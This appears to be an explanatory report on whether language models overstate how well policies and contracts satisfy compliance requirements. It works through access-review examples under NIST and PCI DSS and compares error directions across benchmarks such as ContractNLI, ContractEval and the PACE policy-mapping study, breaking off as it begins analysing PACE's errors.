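# Do language models overstate how well existing controls satisfy a requirement?

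## What does it mean for a control to satisfy a requirement?

Compliance assessment means checking whether an organisation does what a law, a standard or a contract obliges it to do. Auditors, lawyers and security staff have long done this by reading documents, questioning people and testing systems. Organisations now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for some of the reading. Someone pastes in a company policy and a clause from a standard, and asks whether the policy is good enough. The model can pass a policy that falls short, or report a gap that isn't there. To find out which error is more common, we first need a fairly exact idea of what "good enough" means.

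A requirement is an obligation set by a law, standard or contract, stated so that someone can check whether it is met. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word broadly to cover legal and policy obligations as well as the wider protection needs of anyone with a stake in a system. A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure meant to meet a requirement, such as a lock on the server room or a rule that managers must approve new accounts. A policy is a document that sets out what an organisation's people and systems must do.

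In a gap analysis, the assessor (a person or a model) looks for controls that meet each requirement and lists the shortfalls. An audit is more formal, is often done by an outsider, and ends in findings that the organisation has to deal with. In both, the assessor reaches a coverage verdict on each requirement, judging whether the evidence supplied meets it fully, partly or not at all. The requester (whoever asked for the assessment) may well have a stake in the result.

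NIST calls the entries in its catalogue "controls" because an agency picks them to meet obligations that come from elsewhere. But when a company compares its own policies with the catalogue, each entry serves as a requirement and the company's policy is the control. In this report's terms, a study that tests models on "NIST controls" is therefore testing them on requirements.

A requirement also has to be stated so that someone can check it, and many of the catalogue's entries contain blanks. The entry on account management, AC-2, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, tells organisations to review accounts at an "organization-defined frequency". Until the organisation picks a frequency, assessors have nothing definite to check. Once it has picked one, NIST treats the value as part of the control, and assessors work from the completed statement. A model given only the catalogue text,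 with the blank unfilled, therefore has only part of the requirement.

### Relevance and sufficiency

Suppose a company's security standard requires periodic access reviews, in which someone checks whether each account holder still needs their access. Accounts often keep their access after people change jobs or contractors leave. The standard requires the reviews to have a named owner, a frequency, and a scope, meaning the accounts and systems they cover. The only sentence about these reviews in the company's policy is "Access is reviewed periodically."

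Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, use a nearly identical case to distinguish relevance from sufficiency, which are easily confused. Evidence is relevant if it concerns the requirement, and sufficient if it meets every element of the requirement. The company's sentence is clearly relevant, and a keyword search would easily find it.

Whether it is sufficient takes longer to work out, because the assessor has to split the requirement into its elements and look for each:

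- Does the policy commit the company to reviewing access? Yes.
- Does it name an owner? No. The passive verb leaves out whoever does the reviewing.
- Does it set a frequency? No. "Periodically" means that the reviews recur, and a company that looked once every five years would be keeping to its own policy.
- Does it set a scope? No. "Access" might mean every account in the company or only the staff's email.

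That is one of four elements, so the verdict is "partly covered". "Not covered" would also be wrong, because the company already commits to holding reviews and needs to extend a sentence, not write a new policy. Saha and Shukla use the partial label when relevant evidence exists but one or more important elements are incomplete, unclear or absent.

Real requirements can be more demanding than the example. Clause 7.2.4 of PCI DSS, the card-payment industry's security standard, requires a review of all user accounts, including those of outside vendors, at least every six months (PCI Security Standards Council, *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Service Providers and Attestation of Compliance*, 2025). The reviews must check access against each person's job. Someone must deal with any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. A control described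 as "Access is reviewed periodically" meets almost none of these conditions.

The questionnaire also has no box for "partly". A company may tick "In Place" only if it has done the expected testing and met all elements of the requirement as stated. (A separate box exists for companies that meet a requirement with the help of a substitute safeguard.) If it has missed some or all of the elements, the answer is "Not in Place". So the same sentence is rated "partly covered" on a three-level scale and "Not in Place" on this one. The two ratings are compatible if "partly covered" counts as insufficient. From here on, "adequate" means fully covered, and "insufficient" means partly covered or not covered.

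The standard for "fully" also varies, which causes more trouble. Saha and Shukla's top label requires "the main information" needed to document a practice, while the PCI Security Standards Council requires every element. A policy that names an owner, sets a six-month cycle and covers all accounts, but omits management's acknowledgement, could pass under the looser rule and would fail under the stricter one. Anyone who calls a model's verdict too generous is comparing it with a reference verdict, meaning an expert's judgement or a defect that a researcher planted, and needs to know which rule the reference is based on. Experts also find the line between full and partial coverage hard to draw. The two security researchers who labelled the cases for Saha and Shukla disagreed mostly about this, typically where a policy had the right aim but lacked an owner, a scope or a review frequency.

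Sufficiency depends on all the evidence together, and a single sentence can make a control look worse than it is. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2 Account Management* is a real policy on the subject of the example. One item requires "information custodians or other designated staff" to "periodically review existing accounts". An assessor who stopped there would report that the policy sets no review frequency, but two items later the policy has the university review accounts "annually". An assessor has to read both items to find who is responsible for the review and how often it happens, and so to judge the policy fairly.

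An assessor can also ask for things the requirement doesn't contain. NIST's item on account reviews has a blank for frequency but, taken alone, doesn't specify who does the reviewing. To fault a policy under it for lacking an owner, the assessor would need to cite other text. One example is a neighbouring entry in the catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-1*, under which an access control policy must address scope, roles and responsibilities. Without such text, the "gap" is only the assessor's idea of good practice. Saha and Shukla rule this out in their own method, where each gap has to come from the difference between the requirement and the evidence.

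### What a policy cannot show

Suppose the company responds to the criticism by rewriting its sentence to say, "The head of IT reviews every user account, including contractors' accounts, each quarter." The policy now has an owner, a frequency and a scope, and the verdict rises to "fully covered". But the sentence doesn't show whether the head of IT reviewed anything last quarter. Conversely, a company with the old, vague sentence may have an IT head who has reviewed the accounts every quarter for ten years.

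Operating effectiveness means that a control works in practice. NIST's catalogue describes effectiveness as the extent to which a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the outcome the requirement calls for. A companion guide, SP 800-53A, covers how to assess this. When NIST released the draft of the guide's fifth revision, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it warned that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits".

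The assessment procedures show how much of a requirement a policy can establish. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the procedures of SP 800-53A for outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It breaks each requirement into small statements, and the assessor determines whether each is true. The procedure for least privilege (the principle that people get only the access their work needs) includes three statements about access reviews: the organisation has defined how often to review privileges, it reviews them that often to confirm that people still need them, and it reassigns or removes privileges where necessary. A policy can establish that a frequency has been defined, but the other two statements are about what people do.

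Ross and Pillitteri give assessors three methods for finding out about those. Assessors can examine documents, records and settings, interview the people responsible, or test a mechanism or activity by running it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. For this requirement, the things to examine include the results of past privilege reviews and records of removed privileges, as well as the access control policy. The guide leaves the choice of methods to the organisation and sets no minimum number, so it doesn't forbid an assessment based on documents alone. PCI DSS is more specific about its own clause, for which the expected testing is to read the policies, interview the responsible staff and examine the documented results of past reviews.

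Some documents are evidence of what happened in practice, and a language model can read them. For example, a dated log of a quarterly review that names the accounts closed as a result is decent evidence that the review took place. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer checked properly, which is one reason for interviews and tests. A policy records an intention, so even a well-drafted one contains no information about what happened afterwards.

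If the policy alone does not give an assessor enough information to decide, the finding under Ross and Pillitteri's scheme is "other than satisfied", the only alternative to "satisfied". Assessors using the card-industry form likewise record a requirement that needs further testing as "Not in Place". Both put the burden of proof on the organisation. A model that reads the rewritten policy and answers "fully covered" is right about the document, but it would have no evidence for adding that the company reviews its accounts every quarter. Saha and Shukla restrict their labels to documented coverage for this reason.

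### The two errors and what they cost

Overstatement is a coverage verdict more favourable than the reference verdict. Calling the company's original sentence "fully covered" is an overstatement. A milder case is calling a policy "partly covered" when it contains nothing on access reviews. Understatement is a verdict less favourable than the reference, such as wrongly reporting that the Texas policy is missing a frequency.

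Overstatement hides a gap. The company believes its access-review rule meets the standard, but nobody is responsible for the reviews. Perhaps nobody does them, and a contractor who left in the spring can still log in at Christmas. The company learns of the gap from an auditor or, worse, from an intruder. By then, others may also have relied on the false verdict. For example, a service provider submits its card-industry questionnaire, as a declaration of its results, to the payment brand or bank that asked for it.

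Understatement creates needless work. Staff draft a clause the policy already has, and a committee approves it. If a requirement is marked "Not in Place" on the card-industry form, the company may have to write an action plan for a problem it doesn't have.

Overstatement tends to be harder to notice than a false gap, but it isn't always worse. Someone who is told of a false gap may open the policy, find the clause and close the matter, whereas a false "adequate" gives nobody a reason to look again. But an assessor that flagged every requirement would never overstate anything, and it would be useless, because staff would have to read everything themselves and would soon learn to ignore its flags. The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more real gap depends on the requirement. A missing review of administrator accounts probably justifies many, and a missing version number on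 a cover page hardly any.

### Which answer counts as "positive"

Researchers who score yes-or-no judgements call one of the answers "positive". In this report, the positive answer is always "adequate". The true positive rate is the share of truly adequate cases that the assessor calls adequate. The false positive rate is the share of truly insufficient cases that the assessor calls adequate. A plainer name for it is the false-adequate rate, since "false positive" is easy to misread in this subject. The false-gap rate is the share of truly adequate cases in which the assessor reports a gap.

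Many papers count the other way round. They set out to detect violations, so for them "violation" is the positive class, and every label flips:

| What the assessor did | Label if "adequate" is positive | Label if "violation" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Called a sufficient control adequate | True positive | True negative |
| Called an insufficient control adequate | False positive | False negative |
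| Reported a gap in a sufficient control | False negative | False positive |
| Reported a gap in an insufficient control | True negative | True positive |

A sentence such as "the model produced many false positives" can therefore mean that the model was too lenient or too harsh, depending on which result the writer counts as positive. The same goes for recall, the share of actual positives that a model catches. If a paper reports 70 per cent recall on violations, the model missed the other 30 per cent, which is its false-adequate rate.

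Both error rates are needed because adequate and insufficient cases are rarely equally common. At one of the two organisations that Saha and Shukla studied, the experts found full coverage for only 110 of 1,007 requirements (at the other, 130). An assessor at the first organisation that erred 10 per cent of the time in each direction would wrongly fault 11 of the 110 adequate cases and wrongly pass about 90 of the 897 insufficient ones. Its overall accuracy would be 90 per cent, but nearly half of the roughly 189 requirements it called adequate would have a gap.

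## How well do models answer legal questions and review contracts?

Contract review is similar to compliance assessment, because in both someone reads a long document and decides whether it contains what it should. Researchers have tested language models on contracts since at least 2021, and on legal questions more widely, but they mostly report a single figure. This is usually accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, or F1, a kind of average of recall and precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right). Neither figure shows the direction of the errors. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, its mistakes could all be too lenient or all too strict. A few papers print the full counts, and in those, models report terms that aren't in the contract far more often than they miss terms that are.

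### Legal and regulatory questions

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) released *LegalBench*, the best-known collection of legal questions for language models. It has 89,485 items in 162 tasks, according to *Thomson* (2026). In some tasks, a model must spot the legal issue in a set of facts or apply a rule to them. But 118 of the 162 are about interpreting contracts, statutes and other texts, and 86 come from three contract datasets: CUAD, MAUD and ContractNLI.

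GPT-4 did best of the 20 models tested on LegalBench in 2023, according to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025). Two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the LegalBench leaderboard reproduced in *LLMs4All* (2025), and the inexpensive Grok 3 Mini was in the top ten with 82.0 per cent. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. Even an up-to-date LegalBench average couldn't show whether models lean toward "adequate", because a "yes" is good for the client in some tasks, bad in others, and neither in many.

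Scores on exam questions probably also overstate models' legal ability. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, most strong models did better on judicial examination questions than on legal consultation. *PLawBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on Chinese legal practice and found that OpenAI's GPT models sometimes cited statutes no longer in force. An assessor that relies on a repealed statute can pass a control that fails under current law.

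ObliQA is a dataset of questions about regulation. Gokhan and colleagues built it in *RIRAG* (2024) from 40 documents, about 640,000 words in all, from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. They prompted a language model to write questions that a company's compliance officer might ask the regulator. *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025) reports that the finished set has 27,869 questions, 2,786 of them for testing. A system has to find the passages relevant to a question and write an answer from them. The RePASs metric scores the answer partly on whether it covers the obligations in those passages. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024), an entry in a competition on this dataset, therefore used a prompt requiring that "no obligation is missed or implied".

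*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that rulebooks routinely state an obligation in one place and its conditions in another, which makes it harder to answer questions completely. An answer that omits a condition makes the requirement look less demanding than it is, and an assessor who relies on that answer may pass a control that falls short. But ObliQA contains no controls and no task of judging whether they are adequate, so it can't be used to measure how often models wrongly call a control adequate.

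*OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing verdicts on compliance. The researchers split 74 laws and policies, from the EU's AI Act to the terms of Reddit and GitHub, into 12,985 rules. A search agent running on Grok-4.1 then searched the web for real cases under each rule, such as enforcement actions and court rulings, and summarised the background and outcome of each. The resulting dataset has 106,009 cases. The model under test classifies each case as permitted or prohibited, and its score is the average of its F1 on the two classes.

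The best model, GLM-4.5, averaged 93.65 per cent on major laws and 89.61 per cent on the policies of technology platforms. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored between 95 and 97 per cent on EU financial rules, but only 83.91 and 85.75 per cent respectively on rules against bias and discrimination in education. Hu and colleagues examined four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o mini and two small open models), and none reached 80 per cent on the AI Act's chapter on prohibited practices. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

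Overstatement in this test means calling a prohibited case permitted. Hu and colleagues don't report how often that happened, but they give F1 scores for each class. The larger models scored about equally on both. Small models did worse on permitted cases. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, Llama 3.2 3B's F1 was 29 points lower on permitted cases than on prohibited ones. The gap may reflect class balance at least partly, rather than strictness, because F1 favours the more common class and prohibited cases outnumber permitted ones by 65,624 to 40,385. Tossing a coin for every case would give an F1 of about 55 per cent on prohibited cases and 43 per cent on permitted ones.

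The high scores are also probably somewhat inflated. The agent that summarised each case had access to the outcome, and its wording can give the answer away. In one published example, the background to a border-surveillance project already mentions guidelines "avoiding prohibited law enforcement in internal public spaces". Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, scored 88.62 per cent overall, above both Grok-4.1 (85.60) and the larger Qwen2.5-7B (84.94). That would be odd if the task required careful legal judgement, and removing the rule from the prompt is one way to test whether models use it at all. Three doctoral students checked a sample of 2,220 cases, but they rated how well each case matched its rule, not whether the recorded outcome was right.

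### Finding a clause

CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (2021), tests models on the first step of contract review. Law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, read about 500 commercial contracts and marked the passages that belong to 41 types of clause, such as governing law, audit rights and caps on liability. A model gets a contract and a question, such as "Is there an insurance requirement?", and must return the relevant passage or report that there is none.

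LegalBench contains an easier version of the search for clauses in a contract. For each of 38 clause types, Guha and colleagues combined clauses of that type with an equal number drawn at random from other types, and asked the model whether each clause belonged to that type. The model does not have to search a contract that may exceed a hundred pages, and most of the wrong clauses are about unrelated subjects. MAUD, the Merger Agreement Understanding Dataset, uses multiple-choice questions about the terms of merger agreements to test how well models read text rather than find it. It supplies 34 of LegalBench's tasks, but its results there cannot be separated from the overall average.

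In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to CUAD's original task, giving 19 models the full text of 102 contracts and asking 4,128 questions. For about 70 per cent of the questions, the contract doesn't contain the clause asked about, so the right answer is "no related clause". GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 did best, with F1 scores of 0.644 and 0.641, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.523 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.497. Scores varied widely by clause type. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 on governing law but close to zero on uncapped liability, which is rarer and matters more.

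Which error counts as overstatement depends on the clause. If a company needs its supplier to carry insurance, a model overstates the protection when it finds an insurance clause that isn't there. If the company is worried about uncapped liability, a model overstates the protection when it misses a clause that leaves liability uncapped. CUAD includes both kinds of clause.

Liu and colleagues report how often each model answered "no related clause" when the contract had one. They don't report the opposite error, but their other scores imply it, because they also give F2, a relative of F1 that puts more weight on recall. With precision P and recall R,

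2/F1 = 1/P + 1/R  and  5/F2 = 1/P + 4/R.

F1 and F2 together determine precision (P) and recall (R). Since about 30 per cent of the questions have a clause to find, the share of the remaining questions in which the model wrongly reports one is R × (1/P − 1) × 0.3/0.7. The right-hand column below gives this estimate, which assumes that Liu and colleagues pooled all questions when they calculated F1 and F2.

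| Model (2025) | Reported no clause when there was one | Returned a clause when there was none (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 85% |

Models that miss fewer clauses invent more. Gemma 3 4B never wrongly answered "no related clause", apparently because it nearly always returns something. Liu and colleagues, who call this error a form of laziness, describe Gemma's rate of zero as impressive, but its answers would be close to worthless to a company that wants to know whether a protection is in the contract.

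Some of the low F1 scores come from strict scoring, which gives a model credit only if it returns the whole marked passage. GPT-4.1's implied recall is about 69 per cent, so it quoted nearly a quarter of the clauses incompletely, in addition to the 7 per cent it missed outright. A lawyer who saw one of these incomplete quotations would usually find the rest.

### When the contract is silent

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) sets a task closer to compliance. The dataset contains 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which one party promises to keep another's information secret, and 17 statements that a lawyer might want to check. For each agreement and statement, the model must decide whether the agreement entails the statement (makes it true), contradicts it, or doesn't mention it.

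Suppose a company is about to send prototypes to a possible partner, and its rules require an agreement that forbids reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). One of the 17 statements is that the recipient shall not do any reverse engineering. The agreement reads, "The Recipient shall keep the Confidential Information secret and use it only to evaluate the proposed partnership."

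The right answer is "not mentioned". The partner may use what it receives only for evaluation, which might lead a hurried reader to answer "entailed". But evaluating a prototype could well involve opening it up, and the agreement doesn't address that. The answer would be "entailed" if the agreement added "and shall not disassemble or analyse any sample", and "contradicted" if it added "and may disassemble samples for testing".

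For a requirement that the statement be true, "entailed" is the adequate verdict and the other two are insufficient. To answer "entailed" when the agreement is silent is therefore an overstatement, and the company ships its prototypes believing it has a protection that it lacks. To answer "not mentioned" when the ban is there is an understatement. (Some of the 17 statements are permissions, such as the recipient's right to make copies. The owner of the information may prefer those to be false, and for that reader the two errors change places.)

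Koreeda and Manning trained a model on 423 labelled agreements, and it gave the right label 87.5 per cent of the time. It had particular trouble with exceptions, such as when an agreement forbids disclosure to "any person" and then exempts employees, sometimes pages later. When an exception elsewhere in the document reversed the general rule, the model's accuracy on the rarer label fell from 72 per cent to zero, though there were few such cases. A reader who misses the exception will think the agreement is more protective than it is.

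The clearest evidence on the direction of errors comes from Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*. They gave the test portion of ContractNLI, 123 agreements and 2,091 judgements, to ten recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), without training them for the task. They print every model's full counts, which yield these rates:

| Model | Accuracy | Silent, called "entailed" | Contradicted, called "entailed" | Entailed, called "not mentioned" |
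|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 81% | 16% | 23% | 4% |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 79% | 16% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 76% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 76% | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 75% | 32% | 24% | 3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 74% | 23% | 19% | 6% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 72% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 69% | 40% | 25% | 7% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 68% | 37% | 23% | 8% |
| Ministral-3 3B | 57% | 59% | 68% | 7% |

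All ten models found an entailment where the text was silent at least twice as often as they missed a real one, and Ministral-3 14B did so thirteen times as often. If silent and contradicted cases both count as insufficient, Gemma-4 26B has a false-adequate rate of 17 per cent and a false-gap rate of 7 per cent. Larger models within a family mostly made fewer of these overstatements, but they still overstated entailment more often than they missed it.

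Qwen-3.6 35B called 22 per cent of the silent cases "entailed" but also called 19 per cent "contradicted", so its errors don't simply favour good news. The models underuse the label "not mentioned", perhaps partly because of the prompt. Baratov and colleagues asked whether the agreement entails the statement, contradicts it or "is unrelated to" it. A non-disclosure agreement is rarely unrelated to a statement about confidential information, even when it neither entails nor contradicts it, so the wording invites models to confuse relevance with sufficiency.

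The big commercial models do only slightly better than Gemma-4 26B, which runs on consumer hardware. In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave ten models the same 2,091 judgements to make (*Same Scores, Different Decisions*, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.2 per cent right, GPT-5.6 Terra 82.6, Claude Sonnet 5 82.4 and GPT-6 Astra 81.8. Gemma scored within about two percentage points of all four.

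For four models, Zhang and colleagues also broke down accuracy by the correct label on a sample of 93 statements. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 85 per cent of the time when the agreement was silent, so it mistook silence for entailment in at most 15 per cent of those answers. It was right 66 per cent of the time on contradictions, of which there were only 13. Jev, a cheap system with a multiple-choice interface, showed nearly the reverse pattern, with 60 per cent on silent cases and 92 per cent on contradictions. This difference isn't visible in their overall accuracies, which were 85 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 75 per cent for Jev.

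Repeating a question doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues gave the models each statement twelve times, varying what surrounded it. Jev gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on 17 statements, so a majority vote would not correct those errors. The contract did not address 13 of the 17, but Jev answered "contradicted" to eight of them and "entailed" to five.

As of late 2026, none of these general-purpose models matches the small model that Koreeda and Manning trained in 2021. The most likely explanation is that the small model learned its annotators' habits, including where they drew the line between an implied term and an absent one. If so, some of the newer models' "errors" come from drawing that line in a different place.

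*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the original ContractNLI labels are too generous by a strict logical standard. It relabels 400 examples under the rule that a premise entails a hypothesis only if the premise can't be true while the hypothesis is false, with no unstated assumptions. If the premise entails neither the hypothesis nor its opposite, the label is "neutral". For example, an agreement that limits use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed" doesn't entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure. Under this rule, 71 examples moved from "entailed" to "neutral" and 14 moved the other way.

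Even with the rule, two annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the examples. They disagreed mostly over whether an example was "entailed" or "neutral", much as the security researchers in Saha and Shukla's study disagreed over whether coverage was full or partial.

The models look even more lenient when judged against the strict labels. Wang and colleagues gave five models the annotators' own guidelines, which forbid any appeal to legal knowledge or common business practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a neutral case "entailed" in 20.3 per cent of all examples and made the opposite mistake in 2.5 per cent. Neutral cases made up about 48 per cent of the set, so it overstated roughly two in five of them. As shares of all examples, the two error rates were 17.4 and 6.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, and 30.4 and 4.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most even, at 12.1 and 9.8 per cent,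 but the direction of a model's errors can change with the method. When DeepSeek-V3.2 translated the text into formal logic before classifying it, its overstatements fell to 2.9 per cent of all examples and its understatements rose to 26.2 per cent.

The same pattern appears in *FinNLI* (2025), a similar test on financial texts. On one of its two test sets, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 209 of 490 neutral cases "entailed" but only 60 of 953 entailed cases "neutral".

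Models can predict many contract terms from what contracts usually contain. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), models reconstructed masked terms with 61 per cent accuracy when they could see the rest of the contract, only 7.3 percentage points higher than when they could not. This ability is useful for drafting but risky for assessing a contract, because the fact that most agreements ban reverse engineering is no evidence that a particular agreement does.

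### Comparisons with lawyers

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of their models perform about as well as junior legal assistants, but they tested no assistants, so the comparison is a guess. One obstacle to a better comparison is the expert time it would take. The reviewers in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) needed 7.5 to 15 hours to grade batches of 53 to 105 answers to questions about contracts, some as simple as when a contract takes effect.

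A cheaper approach is to test models against material that lawyers have already written. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents an open model specialised in Japanese law, uses published model contracts and their official commentary, written by a drafting committee under lawyers' supervision. The model reads a scenario and one clause proposed by the other side. It then has to list the risks to its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 grades the answer against a checklist of three to six points from the commentary.

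The version trained specially on contracts covered 24 per cent of the checklist points on 93 clauses held back from training, and 24.7 per cent when it could look up statutes. The same model scored 82.9 per cent at drafting a whole contract from a list of agreed terms, so writing down supplied terms is apparently much easier than noticing what is wrong with a clause that reads well. A missed risk makes a clause look better than it is, so most of these misses lean toward overstatement. However, the checklist score does not account for risks the model made up, and a 27-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to how the best models perform.

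The widest gap between a model and human experts comes from a Polish exam for membership of the board that hears public procurement appeals. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models sat the written paper, and both the human examining committee and GPT-4o marked the results. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave GPT-4.1's paper 88 points out of 100, and the committee gave it 37. Almost all of the difference was in legal substance, for which GPT-4o awarded 80 points and the committee 30. Their marks for style and language were 8 and 7.

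This marking task is closer to a coverage verdict than anything in CUAD, because the marker must decide whether a text meets a stated standard. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, marked only a handful of papers, including work by a model from its own family. It gave similar marks to the papers by Claude (90) and the Polish model Bielik (85), so bias toward its own model family is probably not the main explanation.

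### From finding text to judging that it suffices

In a test built like CUAD, a model asked about access reviews would get full marks for returning the policy sentence "Access is reviewed periodically". A program can check the answer by comparing it with the expected text. The test doesn't measure whether the sentence is sufficient to meet a requirement. Scoring that would take a rule for how much is enough and experts who apply it consistently.

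ContractNLI comes closer to this task, since it tests statements like "the policy names an owner for access reviews". But a requirement usually combines several such statements, and a model that is too lenient on each one can be too harsh on the whole requirement. Suppose an assessor splits the access-review requirement into four elements (a commitment to review, an owner, a frequency and a scope) and puts each to Gemma-4 26B. That model labels a statement as entailed 16 per cent of the time when the document is silent on it, and 92 per cent of the time when the document does entail it. If its errors were independent, a policy that lacked only an owner would pass about 12 per cent of the time (0.16 × 0.92³), while a policy with all four elements would fail about 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.92⁴).

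The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that mistakenly finds an owner in "Access is reviewed periodically" will probably find a frequency there too, so the policy will pass more often than the multiplication suggests. Many users also won't split the requirement into parts. They will paste in the policy and ask whether it complies, as AIReg-Bench does with technical documentation and the EU's AI Act. The contract benchmarks don't include questions of that form or a label for "partly".

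## How well do models map policies to security controls?

Security teams ask whether a whole policy covers a whole requirement. Four studies from 2026 compared models' answers to that question with expert verdicts, and three of them included a label for partial coverage. The studies disagree about whether models more often overstate or understate coverage, partly because each set a different threshold for "adequate".

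### A thousand requirements at two organisations

Saha and Shukla ran the largest of the four studies. They took 1,007 entries from NIST's catalogue and asked whether an organisation's written policies cover each one. The policies came from two real, anonymised organisations. Organisation A has 24 policy documents and Organisation B has 31, and each collection runs to about 80,000 words. Two security researchers judged every entry against both collections, agreed on most, and settled the rest by discussion.

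| Expert verdict | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully covered | 110 (11%) | 130 (13%) |
| Partly covered | 421 (42%) | 437 (43%) |
| Not covered | 476 (47%) | 440 (44%) |

The low share of full coverage partly reflects a strict rubric. To call a requirement fully covered, the researchers wanted the policy to state the objective, define the scope, assign responsibility, provide for enforcement or review, and give some procedural guidance. When in doubt, they chose "partly covered". Not every NIST entry requires all five (the item on account reviews, taken alone, names no owner), so the reference verdicts are probably stricter in places than the requirements. A model could therefore look lenient just because it follows the requirement's text.

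Saha and Shukla's system, PACE, cuts the policies into overlapping pieces of roughly 400 words and searches for the pieces closest in meaning to the requirement. A language model then reads those pieces and gives one of the three verdicts. It lists what is missing and suggests a remedy only if the verdict is "partly covered" or "not covered". Checking all 1,007 requirements took about four hours and cost about $85.

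The table gives F1 for the eight models that Saha and Shukla tested. They averaged the scores across the three labels, so the rare label "fully covered" counts as much as the common ones.

| Model | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7% | 64.7% |
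| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.5% | 38.6% |

All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. At Organisation A, the bottom two, Llama and DeepSeek, were right 41 and 35 per cent of the time, while a program that always answers "not covered" would be right 47 per cent of the time. The ranking also changes between organisations. The larger commercial models lost six to eight points of F1 at Organisation B, while Mistral gained almost twenty. A model's score on one company's policies is therefore a rough guide to its score on another's.

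### The procedure matters as much as the model

Saha and Shukla also held the model fixed and changed the procedure around it. The scores match those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Procedure | F1, Organisation A | F1, Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| All policies in the prompt, no search | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| Search for whole documents | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Keyword search for passages | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Search by meaning, then verdict, gaps and advice in one answer | 64.9% | 65.4% |
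| Search by meaning with a second ranking step, then one-step assessment | 74.2% | 69.8% |
| PACE (search by meaning, then verdict, then gaps) | 88.5% | 82.3% |

The top row is closest to what a busy person does, which is paste in everything and ask. At Organisation A, this gave the right verdict 55 per cent of the time, eight percentage points better than always answering "not covered". The same model was right 91 per cent of the time under PACE. Newer models probably handle 80,000 words of input better, so the difference may be smaller today, but Saha and Shukla's study can't show whether it is.

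Keyword search helps only a little, because policies and standards use different words for the same thing. A company may write about "leavers" where NIST's catalogue uses the term "terminated" users. Retrieving whole documents brings back most of the irrelevant text that the search was meant to remove.

PACE and the procedure in the fourth row use the same kind of search, yet PACE scores 24 points higher at Organisation A and 17 points higher at Organisation B. The main difference is that PACE first asks for the verdict on its own. Saha and Shukla suggest that a model asked for everything at once may find a passage on the right subject and treat the requirement as fully addressed. That is plausible, but they don't report whether the extra errors were too generous. They also designed both PACE and the procedures they compared it with, and people usually tune the system they are proposing more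 carefully.

The search for relevant policy passages can also fail. Saha and Shukla checked 200 requirements per organisation by hand. The top-ranked passage was relevant for 72 per cent of requirements at Organisation A and 69 per cent at Organisation B, and was enough on its own for a verdict for 69 and 66 per cent. When the search misses a passage, the policy looks worse than it is, as the Texas university's would to an assessor who read only one of its items on account reviews. Poor search therefore tends to produce false gaps, so any tendency to overstate must come from how the model reads the passages it finds.

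### Which way PACE's errors lean

The stronger models mostly erred by confusing full coverage with partial coverage, or partial coverage with none. Such mistakes can overstate or understate coverage, and the scores Saha and Shukla report are enough to estimate how many of each the best model made.

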